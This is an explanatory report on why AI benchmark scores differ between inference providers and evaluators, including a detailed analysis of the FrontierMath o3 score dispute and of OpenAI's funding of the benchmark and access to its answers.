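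Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else constant. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs instead of its usual 16. It retried each failed request up to three times and counted the question as wrong if every retry failed. OpenRouter donated the credits for the tests on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

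Scores differed between providers for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of GLM-4.6's scores on 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. A gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be only about 4.5 points even for single runs on different questions.

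Epoch AI traced the low scores to several faults:

| Fault | Providers affected |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests because too many arrived at once (rate limits) | Parasail, DeepInfra, Mancer and others |
| Answers came back empty or cut off before reaching the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real output limit was lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Cerebras and others |
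| The reasoning-effort setting never reached the model | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |

How an evaluator connects to a provider can also affect the score. Fireworks did well through its own API but returned rate-limit errors and incomplete answers through OpenRouter. Epoch AI left out providers whose output limits were too low for a model to finish the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond.

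Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes the gaps look larger. A model that is 80% accurate when it answers would score below 40% only if more than half of its questions failed, so such a score mostly measures the provider's reliability. Epoch AI clears all errors before publishing a score on its public benchmarking hub, "except in pathological cases", so provider faults should distort those scores less than the experiment suggests. However, a cut-off answer or an ignored setting may not trigger an error message, so an evaluator can miss it.

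Epoch AI also found that providers were noticeably worse at serving newer models, such as GLM-4.6, than established ones like Qwen3. It says new models often launch with bugs that providers fix over time. A comparison of a few models is weak evidence for a general rule, but gpt-oss-120b also had this problem when it was released in August 2025.

### One model on many providers, 2025 and 2026

Within two weeks of the release of gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis tested it on 11 providers, running AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, 32 times on each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores as of August 15 and August 20. The table compares some of these scores with the providers' results on a broader Artificial Analysis test in November 2026.

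| Provider | AIME, August 15, 2025 (%) | AIME, August 20, 2025 (%) | Endpoint Accuracy Index, November 2026 (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 | 78 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed | not listed |

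A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Fixing this raised the median score by four problems out of 30. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its very low score.

Amazon's problem also appeared on GPQA Diamond. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Artificial Analysis found Amazon's version scored 6.3 points below the leading provider's, although the score later improved. That gap is more than twice any in Epoch AI's comparison of developers' scores with its own.

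Artificial Analysis launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. It runs three tests on each provider and on its own copy of the official weights, which serves as the reference. The tests cover tool calling (500 tasks), hard academic questions (250) and recall from long documents (25). The index is the average of three ratios:

index = ⅓ × (tool-calling ratio + reasoning ratio + long-document ratio)

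where each ratio is the provider's score divided by the reference score. A good average can hide a serious fault. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, a ratio of about 59%. If they matched the reference on the other two tests, their index would still be 86%.

In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 13 of 15 providers have an index of at least 90%. Together AI went from a tie for first place in 2025 to second-to-last, while Amazon went from last place on August 20, 2025, to first. These changes show that a provider's old result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its current accuracy on another. Because the tests are different, they don't prove that Together AI's service got worse and Amazon's improved.

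The index does not measure reliability. DeepInfra has an index of 98% for gpt-oss-120b, even though 31.6% of requests to it failed in Artificial Analysis' speed and reliability tests. An evaluator who had the same failure rate and counted every failed request as a wrong answer would record about two-thirds of the reference score.

A new model's scores don't always vary much between providers. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with indexes between 95% and 101%. These results come from months after the release, so they can't show how well providers served the model in its first days. Artificial Analysis also lists 11 providers for GLM-5.2, with indexes from 73% to 100%, nine of them at 93% or higher. Restrictive output limits were a major cause of the low scores.

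### Serving software and substituted models

Even without an obvious fault, a model's score can vary between providers because they use different inference engines, the programs that run the model's calculations. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) finds that changing the engine often shifts accuracy by several percentage points. The models ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. However, their scores were often far apart, and changing the engine is more likely to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

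*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) separates the effect of the inference engine from that of its default settings. For the same model and benchmark, scores varied between engines with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points (variance 0.00074). Including sampling noise and each engine's default settings raised the standard deviation to about 4.4 points. An evaluator can remove part of this variation by specifying the settings instead of using the provider's defaults.

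A provider may also knowingly serve a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers can cut costs by using a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights with less numerical precision. *KBF* (2026) audited 42 services on 11 platforms that resell access to models, and 12 of the services gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of those 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive closed models in the audit. An evaluator who saves money by using a reseller may publish another model's score as Claude's. Using Anthropic's own API avoids this risk.

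*DiFR* (2025) compared several providers' answers with those from a local copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found large differences between providers. A statistical mismatch doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because it could come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference in the chat template (the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model reads).

### Interface effects

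Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so evaluators can use the same code for many models. But the Chinese developer MiniMax, quoted by Willison, says that Chat Completions has no way to send a model's earlier reasoning back to it. In agentic tasks, the model therefore has to continue after each tool call without the reasoning behind its previous steps.

OpenAI and MiniMax claim that keeping this reasoning raises scores:

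| Developer making the claim | Benchmark | Claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | up to 3% |
| OpenAI | tau-bench | 5% |
| MiniMax | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 points (67.2 to 69.4) |
| MiniMax | BrowseComp (web research) | 12.6 points (31.4 to 44.0) |
| MiniMax | Tau², a newer version of tau-bench | 23 points (64 to 87) |

OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* bases the 3% figure on internal tests with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI wants customers to switch to its newer Responses API, so it has an interest in the result. OpenAI attributes the 5% gain with GPT-5 entirely to preserved reasoning.

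Epoch AI describes the 23-point gain as the difference between MiniMax's own interface and Chat Completions. But MiniMax (2025) compared keeping the reasoning with discarding it, so another interface that returns the reasoning should give a similar benefit. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra provide some independent support for the general claim, but they don't isolate the effect of keeping the reasoning.

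*OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* describes outside researchers' finding that some models behaved substantially differently through the newer Responses API than through Chat Completions. The researchers suspected that only fine-tuned models were affected, and recommended Chat Completions for those.

### Tools for checking providers

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check third-party providers, because customers may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot released the K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 after finding that Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors" (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends Moonshot's official prompts to a provider and compares the provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

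Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether a model calls a tool in the same cases as it does through Moonshot's own API, and whether each call has a valid format. In results from November 15, 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's API and 1,703 through Fireworks, 13% fewer. All the calls through both had a valid format, so a format check alone would not have detected the difference.

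To measure agreement on when to call a tool, Moonshot uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (cases where both made a call) / (provider's calls + Moonshot's calls)

Even if Moonshot's API had made a call in every case where Fireworks did, F1 could be at most 2 × 1,703 / (1,703 + 1,958), or 93%. Some disagreement is normal because the model's output is partly random.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot expanded the tool when it released Kimi K2.6. Many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began enforcing the right ones on its own API. It then found widespread differences between that API and third-party providers. The new version first checks that a provider enforces the settings, then tests image reading, long answers, tool calling and programming. The long-answer test uses AIME 2025 because some faults, including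 damage from quantization, don't show up in short answers. The full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

OpenAI also added a compatibility test to its gpt-oss repository, according to Willison. Such tests check whether a provider matches the developer's intended setup, but passing Moonshot's test does not confirm Moonshot's benchmark scores. A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and send only those to the correct model.

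### Low scores in a model's first days

Independent evaluators want to publish scores for a new model soon after its release, when its providers are most likely to have bugs. Azure ran gpt-oss-120b at the wrong reasoning effort in the model's first days, so someone who tested it there could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated its scores. A low score obtained through a third-party provider in the first week is therefore weak evidence against a developer's claim until the evaluator has ruled out a fault or repeated the test elsewhere.

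However, fixing a fault can compromise the check on the developer's score. Epoch AI says that evaluators often have to experiment with third-party APIs until they can replicate known scores. If an evaluator keeps changing providers and settings until they get the developer's score, the match does not confirm it, because the evaluator would have rejected any other result.

Suppose a model's true score is 80%, its developer has published 83%, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single run would reach 82% or more about 9% of the time. But an evaluator who tries up to ten equally good setups, and stops at the first score of at least 82%, would get such a score about 62% of the time. The evaluator would seem to confirm the developer's score, even though it is three points too high.

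An evaluator can check a provider for faults without trying to match the published score. Error logs show rejected requests, and unusually short outputs suggest a token limit or an ignored reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring providers of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as its own reference deployments. Those deployments follow the developer's serving instructions, but Artificial Analysis doesn't adjust them to match the developer's benchmark scores. Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for closed models because they can't host the weights.

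Evaluators can still use a published score to find a working provider for a different test. If an evaluator tunes its setup until Kimi K2.6 matches Moonshot's AIME score, the match is only weak evidence that Moonshot's score is accurate. But the evaluator can then run a private benchmark for the first time without changing the setup, and the private score is an independent measurement.

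## OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3 and o3-mini

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap was wider for the smaller o3-mini, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI. Sampling noise can't produce gaps this large. The most likely main cause is that OpenAI used a much more powerful setup, although it also used a smaller set of problems and, for o3, an earlier version of the model.

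### The scores in order

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on December 20, 2024. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said that existing models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to an automatic transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. The Decoder gives the exact figure as 25.2%. Some press reports, including Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025), quote Chen as saying "test-time compute", which is the computation a model uses to answer a question. He almost certainly meant test-time compute, since he had used the full phrase a few minutes earlier when discussing a programming score.

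OpenAI's chart also had a darker bar at about 7 or 8%. The presenters didn't mention it, and viewers had to guess what the two shades meant. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later pointed out that the announcements for o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more.

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025. In the launch post, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on its first attempt, using high reasoning effort and a Python tool. OpenAI called this number provisional, and the chart in the post showed only the scores without tools. Epoch AI then ran o3-mini at high effort in its own scaffold and got 11%.

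Epoch AI published its result for the released o3 on April 18. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came third, behind o3-mini and the new o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%.

| Model | OpenAI's higher score (%) | OpenAI's lower score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2 | 10 or less | about 10 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | over 32 | 10 or less | 11 |

For each model, Epoch AI's score is close to the lower of OpenAI's two scores. OpenAI presumably tested each model on the same problems both times. If so, the change of setup alone shifted o3's score by at least 15 points and o3-mini's by at least 22.

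Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gaps may be due to OpenAI using a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. Epoch AI could only guess, because it took no part in OpenAI's runs.

### A stronger scaffold

Epoch AI's scaffold lets a model reason, run Python code and submit its answer as a short Python function. Access to Python therefore can't explain why OpenAI got 32% for o3-mini and Epoch AI got 11%.

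The two Python tools may have been very different, though. Epoch AI's tool stops any calculation after 30 seconds. It also saves nothing between calls, so the model has to define its variables again each time. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare this with OpenAI's tool. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) confirm in *Beyond benchmark scores* that OpenAI used its own scaffold for o3-mini and that Epoch AI doesn't have the code.

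The o3-mini launch post contains indirect evidence that OpenAI had a strong scaffold at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. This 22-point gain in programming makes a similar gain in mathematics more plausible, though it doesn't prove one.

### More computation

Chen's remark about "aggressive" settings is direct evidence that OpenAI used extra computation for o3. OpenAI also used a lot of computation on another benchmark at the time, when it had ARC Prize test o3 on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024.

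*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by a former mathematics olympiad competitor, reports that Glazer said OpenAI's results for o3-mini depended on far longer reasoning than users could get. The model often used the extra time to find and correct its own mistakes.

Epoch AI limited models to 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when it raised the limit to 1 million. The old limit probably explains little of the gap by itself. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 at medium effort scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with the new one. But it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the four-point increase was probably luck.

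To raise o3's score substantially, OpenAI would have had to make it reason for longer or run it many times and combine the answers. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run but 46% at least once in 32 runs, and majority voting could capture part of that difference. OpenAI's phrase "on the first attempt" means that o3-mini didn't get credit for the best of several submissions, but the system could still have compared many drafts before submitting one.

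The scores by difficulty also suggest that computation mattered. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the problems in the hardest of the three tiers, only slightly below its overall 32%. In Epoch AI's tests, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning would be most useful on hard problems, so it could explain this difference, but so could a better scaffold, and the published scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

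### 180 problems and 290 problems

OpenAI tested o3 on a version of FrontierMath from November 26, 2024, according to an OpenAI thread quoted by Zvi in *o3, Oh My*. That version had 180 problems. Epoch AI used a version from February 2025 with 290 private problems, after making ten others public. If the added problems were much harder, the same system would score lower on the larger set.

We can calculate the largest drop this could cause. Suppose the system solves none of the added problems, and the ten public problems all come from those it had already solved. Then:

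lowest score on the 290 problems = (OpenAI's score × 180 − 10) / 290

o3: (0.252 × 180 − 10) / 290 ≈ 12.2%

o3-mini: (0.32 × 180 − 10) / 290 ≈ 16.4%

Epoch AI's scores of about 10% and 11% have standard errors of about 1.8 points. For o3, the calculated minimum is only 1.2 standard errors above Epoch AI's score, so the change of problems could explain almost the whole gap. For o3-mini, the minimum is 5.4 points, or about three standard errors, above Epoch AI's score, so something else must have contributed.

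Even for o3, this test is too generous, because the two parties shared most of the problems OpenAI used. As with GPQA Diamond, only the variation between runs matters for shared problems. Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 allow us to estimate it. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt adds a new success with probability (1 − p)p, which is also the variance of a single attempt. The average gain from a second attempt therefore equals the average variance between runs:

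σ² = (share solved in two attempts) − (share solved in one) ≈ 0.054

This is about 26% of GPT-5's total variance of 0.29 × 0.71. If the share is similar for o3, the part of Epoch AI's standard error that comes from variation between runs is about 0.9 points. Even allowing for some noise in OpenAI's own score, o3 is about two standard errors below the minimum.

The minimum is also unrealistic because it requires o3 to fail on all 120 added problems. If o3 solved 10% of them, its score would be about 16%. If the added problems were all as hard as the hardest tier, OpenAI's result on that tier implies that o3-mini would score about 28% on the larger set in OpenAI's setup, even after losing ten problems it had solved. The change of problems would then account for about four of the 21 points between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's.

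These calculations assume that the 290 problems include all of the original 180 except any that Epoch AI made public. Epoch AI hasn't said this outright, but several of its statements are consistent with it. It described its o3-mini test as using "the full FM set", and Ho and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had tested the model on "a subset of FrontierMath". OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The February 2025 version has exactly 300, including the public ones, so a separate set of 180 would exceed the number OpenAI owns.

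Epoch AI may still have replaced some problems, but to lower o3-mini's minimum to 11%, it would have had to drop about 16 that o3-mini had solved, in addition to the ten public ones. That seems unlikely, since even the major revision in June 2026 removed only five problems from these tiers.

(The score of 25.2% is also slightly odd. On 180 problems, 45 correct answers give 25.0% and 46 give 25.6%, so a single run can't produce it. OpenAI may have averaged at least three runs or left out some problems.)

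### A different version of o3

A fourth possible cause, which Epoch AI doesn't list, is that OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had made the change. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized the released model for speed and practical use.

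There is less evidence that this change lowered o3's FrontierMath score. The preview scored 10% or less in OpenAI's weaker setup, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's. If the released model were much worse at mathematics, we would expect it to score lower than the preview did in OpenAI's weaker setup, unless Epoch AI's setup was better.

The change of model may have widened the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3, but a gap of this size can arise without such a change. OpenAI published its 32% for o3-mini on the day it released the model, and its post presents the score as belonging to the released version, yet the gap for o3-mini is larger than the gap for o3. Glazer was "pretty sure" that no publicly accessible method could reach the higher o3-mini score. OpenAI may have tested an internal version, but a stronger setup would explain his remark equally well.

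### Whether OpenAI misled people

The main argument against OpenAI is that Chen compared o3's score in a very expensive setup with the 2% that other models scored in ordinary ones. The darker bar, at 7 or 8%, was probably the fairer comparison and would still have been an impressive result. But he never mentioned it, and headlines and articles repeated the 25%. Fortune (2025), for example, compared o3's "shade over 25%" with scores below 2% for GPT-4 and Gemini.

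Even experts read too much into o3's score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Glazer, who led the work on the benchmark, expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad because of it. When o3-mini came out with an even higher claimed score, the post's author couldn't get it to solve a single recent Olympiad problem in the ordinary chat interface. The comparison isn't exact because of that interface, but most of OpenAI's customers used it too.

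In OpenAI's defence, Chen stated the condition aloud, the lower score was on the chart, and the company said at the start of the livestream that it wasn't releasing o3 that day. According to Dataconomy, Epoch AI later noted that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's own 10%. OpenAI was more careful in the o3-mini post, where it named the tool and the reasoning effort and said that the chart showed something else.

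The higher scores also seem to be real. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, though Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without its own test. OpenAI later gave Epoch AI the full reasoning for 29 of o3-mini's attempts, 13 of them correct. Mathematicians who read the reasoning found that the model had usually reached its correct answers by solving the problem properly, not by guessing. OpenAI chose which attempts to share, so this sample can't confirm o3-mini's overall score of 32%.

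OpenAI probably reported o3's score accurately but presented it misleadingly. OpenAI's word "aggressive" could mean ten times the usual computation or a thousand times, so nobody could reproduce the score or judge what that would cost. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by labelling the two bars in its chart. The o3-mini post is harder to fault, although it also omits the amount of computation.

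### Later OpenAI models

By October 2025, the highest score Epoch AI had seen from any model in a single run on the 290 problems was 29%. OpenAI had claimed 32% for o3-mini more than eight months earlier. A reader who took that claim as a measure of ordinary performance would have concluded that models could already score above 30% on Epoch AI's test, when none had done so in a single run eight months later.

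OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can search the web, 16 times on the 290 problems, and Epoch AI graded the answers. It solved 27% of the problems in an average run, the same as Epoch AI's own score for GPT-5 at high effort. Since ChatGPT Agent was newer than o3-mini and had more tools, its lower score is another sign that o3-mini's 32% depended on unusually heavy computation, an easier set of problems, or both.

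Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, first in the web app and then in Epoch AI's own scaffold. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, or 13%, though not the same six (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). The equal scores suggest that the scaffold didn't lower GPT-5 Pro's score much, but with 48 problems each score has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

When the API kept timing out for GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI staff entered the Tier 4 problems on the ChatGPT website by hand, and the model scored 31% (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 Pro before its release, and the model scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). With early access, an independent score can be ready when the developer announces a model, whereas the independent score for o3 came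 four months after the announcement.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's figure is 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These are probably the same result, because the revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems and 40 correct answers give 97.6%, which rounds to 98%. Thirty-nine correct answers would give 95.1%.

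The two figures may come from the same run, in which case the match doesn't count as a reproduction. Even separate runs would probably have agreed closely, because a model that solves 40 of 41 problems in an ordinary setup can gain only one more from a better scaffold or extra computation. In contrast, o3 had about 90% of the benchmark left to solve.

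## What makes an evaluator independent: FrontierMath's funding and access

Epoch AI's score of about 10% for o3 is independent in the basic sense, because OpenAI didn't measure it. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns the problems at its core and had most of the answers when Epoch AI ran the test. Whether that makes Epoch AI less independent depends on what the word means. People use it for answers to six different questions:

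| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | They choose the setup and could misreport the result |
| Who pays? | The evaluator may want more money from the same source |
| Who owns the tasks? | The owner decides who may see them |
| Who has seen the answers? | A developer could train its model on them |
| Who controls access to the model? | A developer can refuse early access to evaluators it dislikes |
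| Who may stop publication? | Readers may see only the flattering results |

### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in a November 2024 paper. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The paper didn't mention OpenAI, but on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI added a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that an agreement had kept Epoch AI from revealing the support earlier.

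The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see the answers. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the contractor, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organization had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes his reply.

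Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer wrote on Reddit that the organization couldn't yet vouch for OpenAI's score, although he personally believed it. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI hadn't answered a question about this when Meyer's article came out on January 21.

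### The terms of the agreement

Epoch AI then published a clarification saying that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.) OpenAI would get the statements and solutions for 250 of the 300 problems, but only the statements for the other 50, which were a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Epoch AI didn't mention the promise not to train on the problems in the clarification, so Besiroglu's reply is the main evidence for it.

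With these terms, the six questions have different answers for OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch AI's:

| Question | OpenAI's score, December 2024 | Epoch AI's score, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Who paid? | OpenAI | OpenAI for the problems, mainly donors for Epoch AI's other costs |
| Who owned the tasks? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who had seen the answers? | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems |
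| Who controlled access to the model? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but it had released o3 to customers |
| Who could stop publication? | OpenAI | Nobody, under the agreement |

Epoch AI was free to publish its own results, and it published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's. This is better evidence of independence than any contract term, because an evaluator that wanted to please its funder could have delayed or omitted the result.

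Epoch AI had the right to publish scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly when explaining where the benchmark came from. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. In the six weeks between the two events, anyone who read about FrontierMath could reasonably have assumed that no AI company had seen the answers.

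### Where Epoch AI's accounts differ

Besiroglu wrote as if the holdout set already existed, calling it "unseen-by-OpenAI" and saying that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the clarification also describes it as unfinished. Besiroglu was most likely describing a plan in the present tense. Nobody could have used held-out problems to check OpenAI's score in December, because the set wasn't ready.

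The accounts also differ on what OpenAI would see before the test. According to Search Engine Journal, Glazer promised a test in which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems". Under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would get the statements of all 50 problems in advance. A test on those problems can show that a model didn't memorize Epoch AI's solutions, but it wouldn't meet Glazer's standard of zero prior exposure.

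A third difference is over what Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians who contributed problems. Besiroglu said that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. According to the clarification, the agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor without naming it, and Besiroglu said that some contributors had heard about funding from an unnamed lab. However, the clarification doesn't say whether Epoch AI could have told contributors that the sponsor would receive their problems and solutions. A mathematician deciding whether to contribute would probably have cared more about that than about the funding.

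### Whether access invalidates OpenAI's scores

The argument for ignoring OpenAI's o3 score is that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, that it had a lot to gain from a high score, and that nobody could check what it did. A developer with the solutions can raise its score without making its model better at mathematics.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI had the solutions. The simplest way to misuse them would be to train o3 on them. OpenAI had promised not to, but Epoch AI can't inspect OpenAI's training data. A company could also break such a promise by accident if a copy of the problems ended up in one of its datasets.

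The pattern of scores doesn't look like memorization, though. Recalling a memorized answer should take little computation, but o3 reached 25% only with a lot of it. The reasoning that OpenAI chose to share for o3-mini also consisted mostly of real solutions.

OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between models, by testing many versions of o3 and keeping the one with the highest score. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly forbid this. Within days of the controversy, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out this kind of selection, but outsiders can't verify his statement.

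We can estimate how much this kind of selection could add by luck. Suppose that o3 could really solve 10% of the problems, and that OpenAI tested 100 equally good versions on the 180 problems it used. The standard error of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 180), or 2.2 points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value:

expected best score ≈ 10% + 2.5 × 2.2 points ≈ 16%

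That is well short of 25%, and it's probably an overestimate, because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, so their scores aren't independent. Selection could have added a few points but is very unlikely to explain most of the score.

Marcus also raised the possibility of data augmentation, which here would mean writing new problems modelled on the originals and training on those. The model would then improve more at FrontierMath's kind of problem than at mathematics in general. This is the hardest misuse to detect, because the model would also do better on the held-out problems, which are of the same kind.

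#### OpenAI's incentives

Glazer thought that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, calls this naive. He argues that scientists can usually trust one another's results because a scientist caught lying loses their career. A technology company in a winner-take-all market may need a lie to last only until it has an unbeatable lead, because customers will then have nowhere else to go when the truth comes out.

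Romer is right that reputation constrains companies less than Glazer assumed, but having an incentive to lie isn't evidence that a company lied. If OpenAI had been willing to invent a number, it would also have had little reason to put a much less impressive one next to it in its launch chart.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer test o3 independently. Epoch AI did test it three months later, but part of the prediction holds up. Epoch AI tested the released model in its own setup and mostly on problems OpenAI had solutions to, so this wasn't the airtight test Glazer had described.

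OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems is a good reason to treat its score as unverified, but the evidence doesn't support ignoring the score. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to choose between models, and the known differences in setup can explain most of the gap with Epoch AI's score.

#### An advantage over other developers

Access matters more for comparisons between companies. OpenAI can run FrontierMath on experimental models as often as it likes, while Google and Anthropic have to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs. Even if OpenAI never trains on the problems, its researchers can learn which kinds of problem their models fail on and which setup works best.

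A developer that has a benchmark's answers can also dispute them. The article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected, which led to Epoch AI's audit and the June 2026 correction. No other developer could have checked the answers to the problems its models lost points on. The advantage was probably small in this case, because Epoch AI used both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems before mathematicians reviewed them.

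### Scores on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's models benefit from its access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, along with the exact terms of access at the time. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. An earlier Epoch AI post gives enough detail for a similar comparison for GPT-5 Pro:

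| Model and tier | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (in either of two runs) | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points lower on the held-out problems than on the rest. We'd expect such a gap if OpenAI's access helped, but Epoch AI found that it wasn't statistically significant. Its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +25 points, which is consistent with either no advantage or a very large one.

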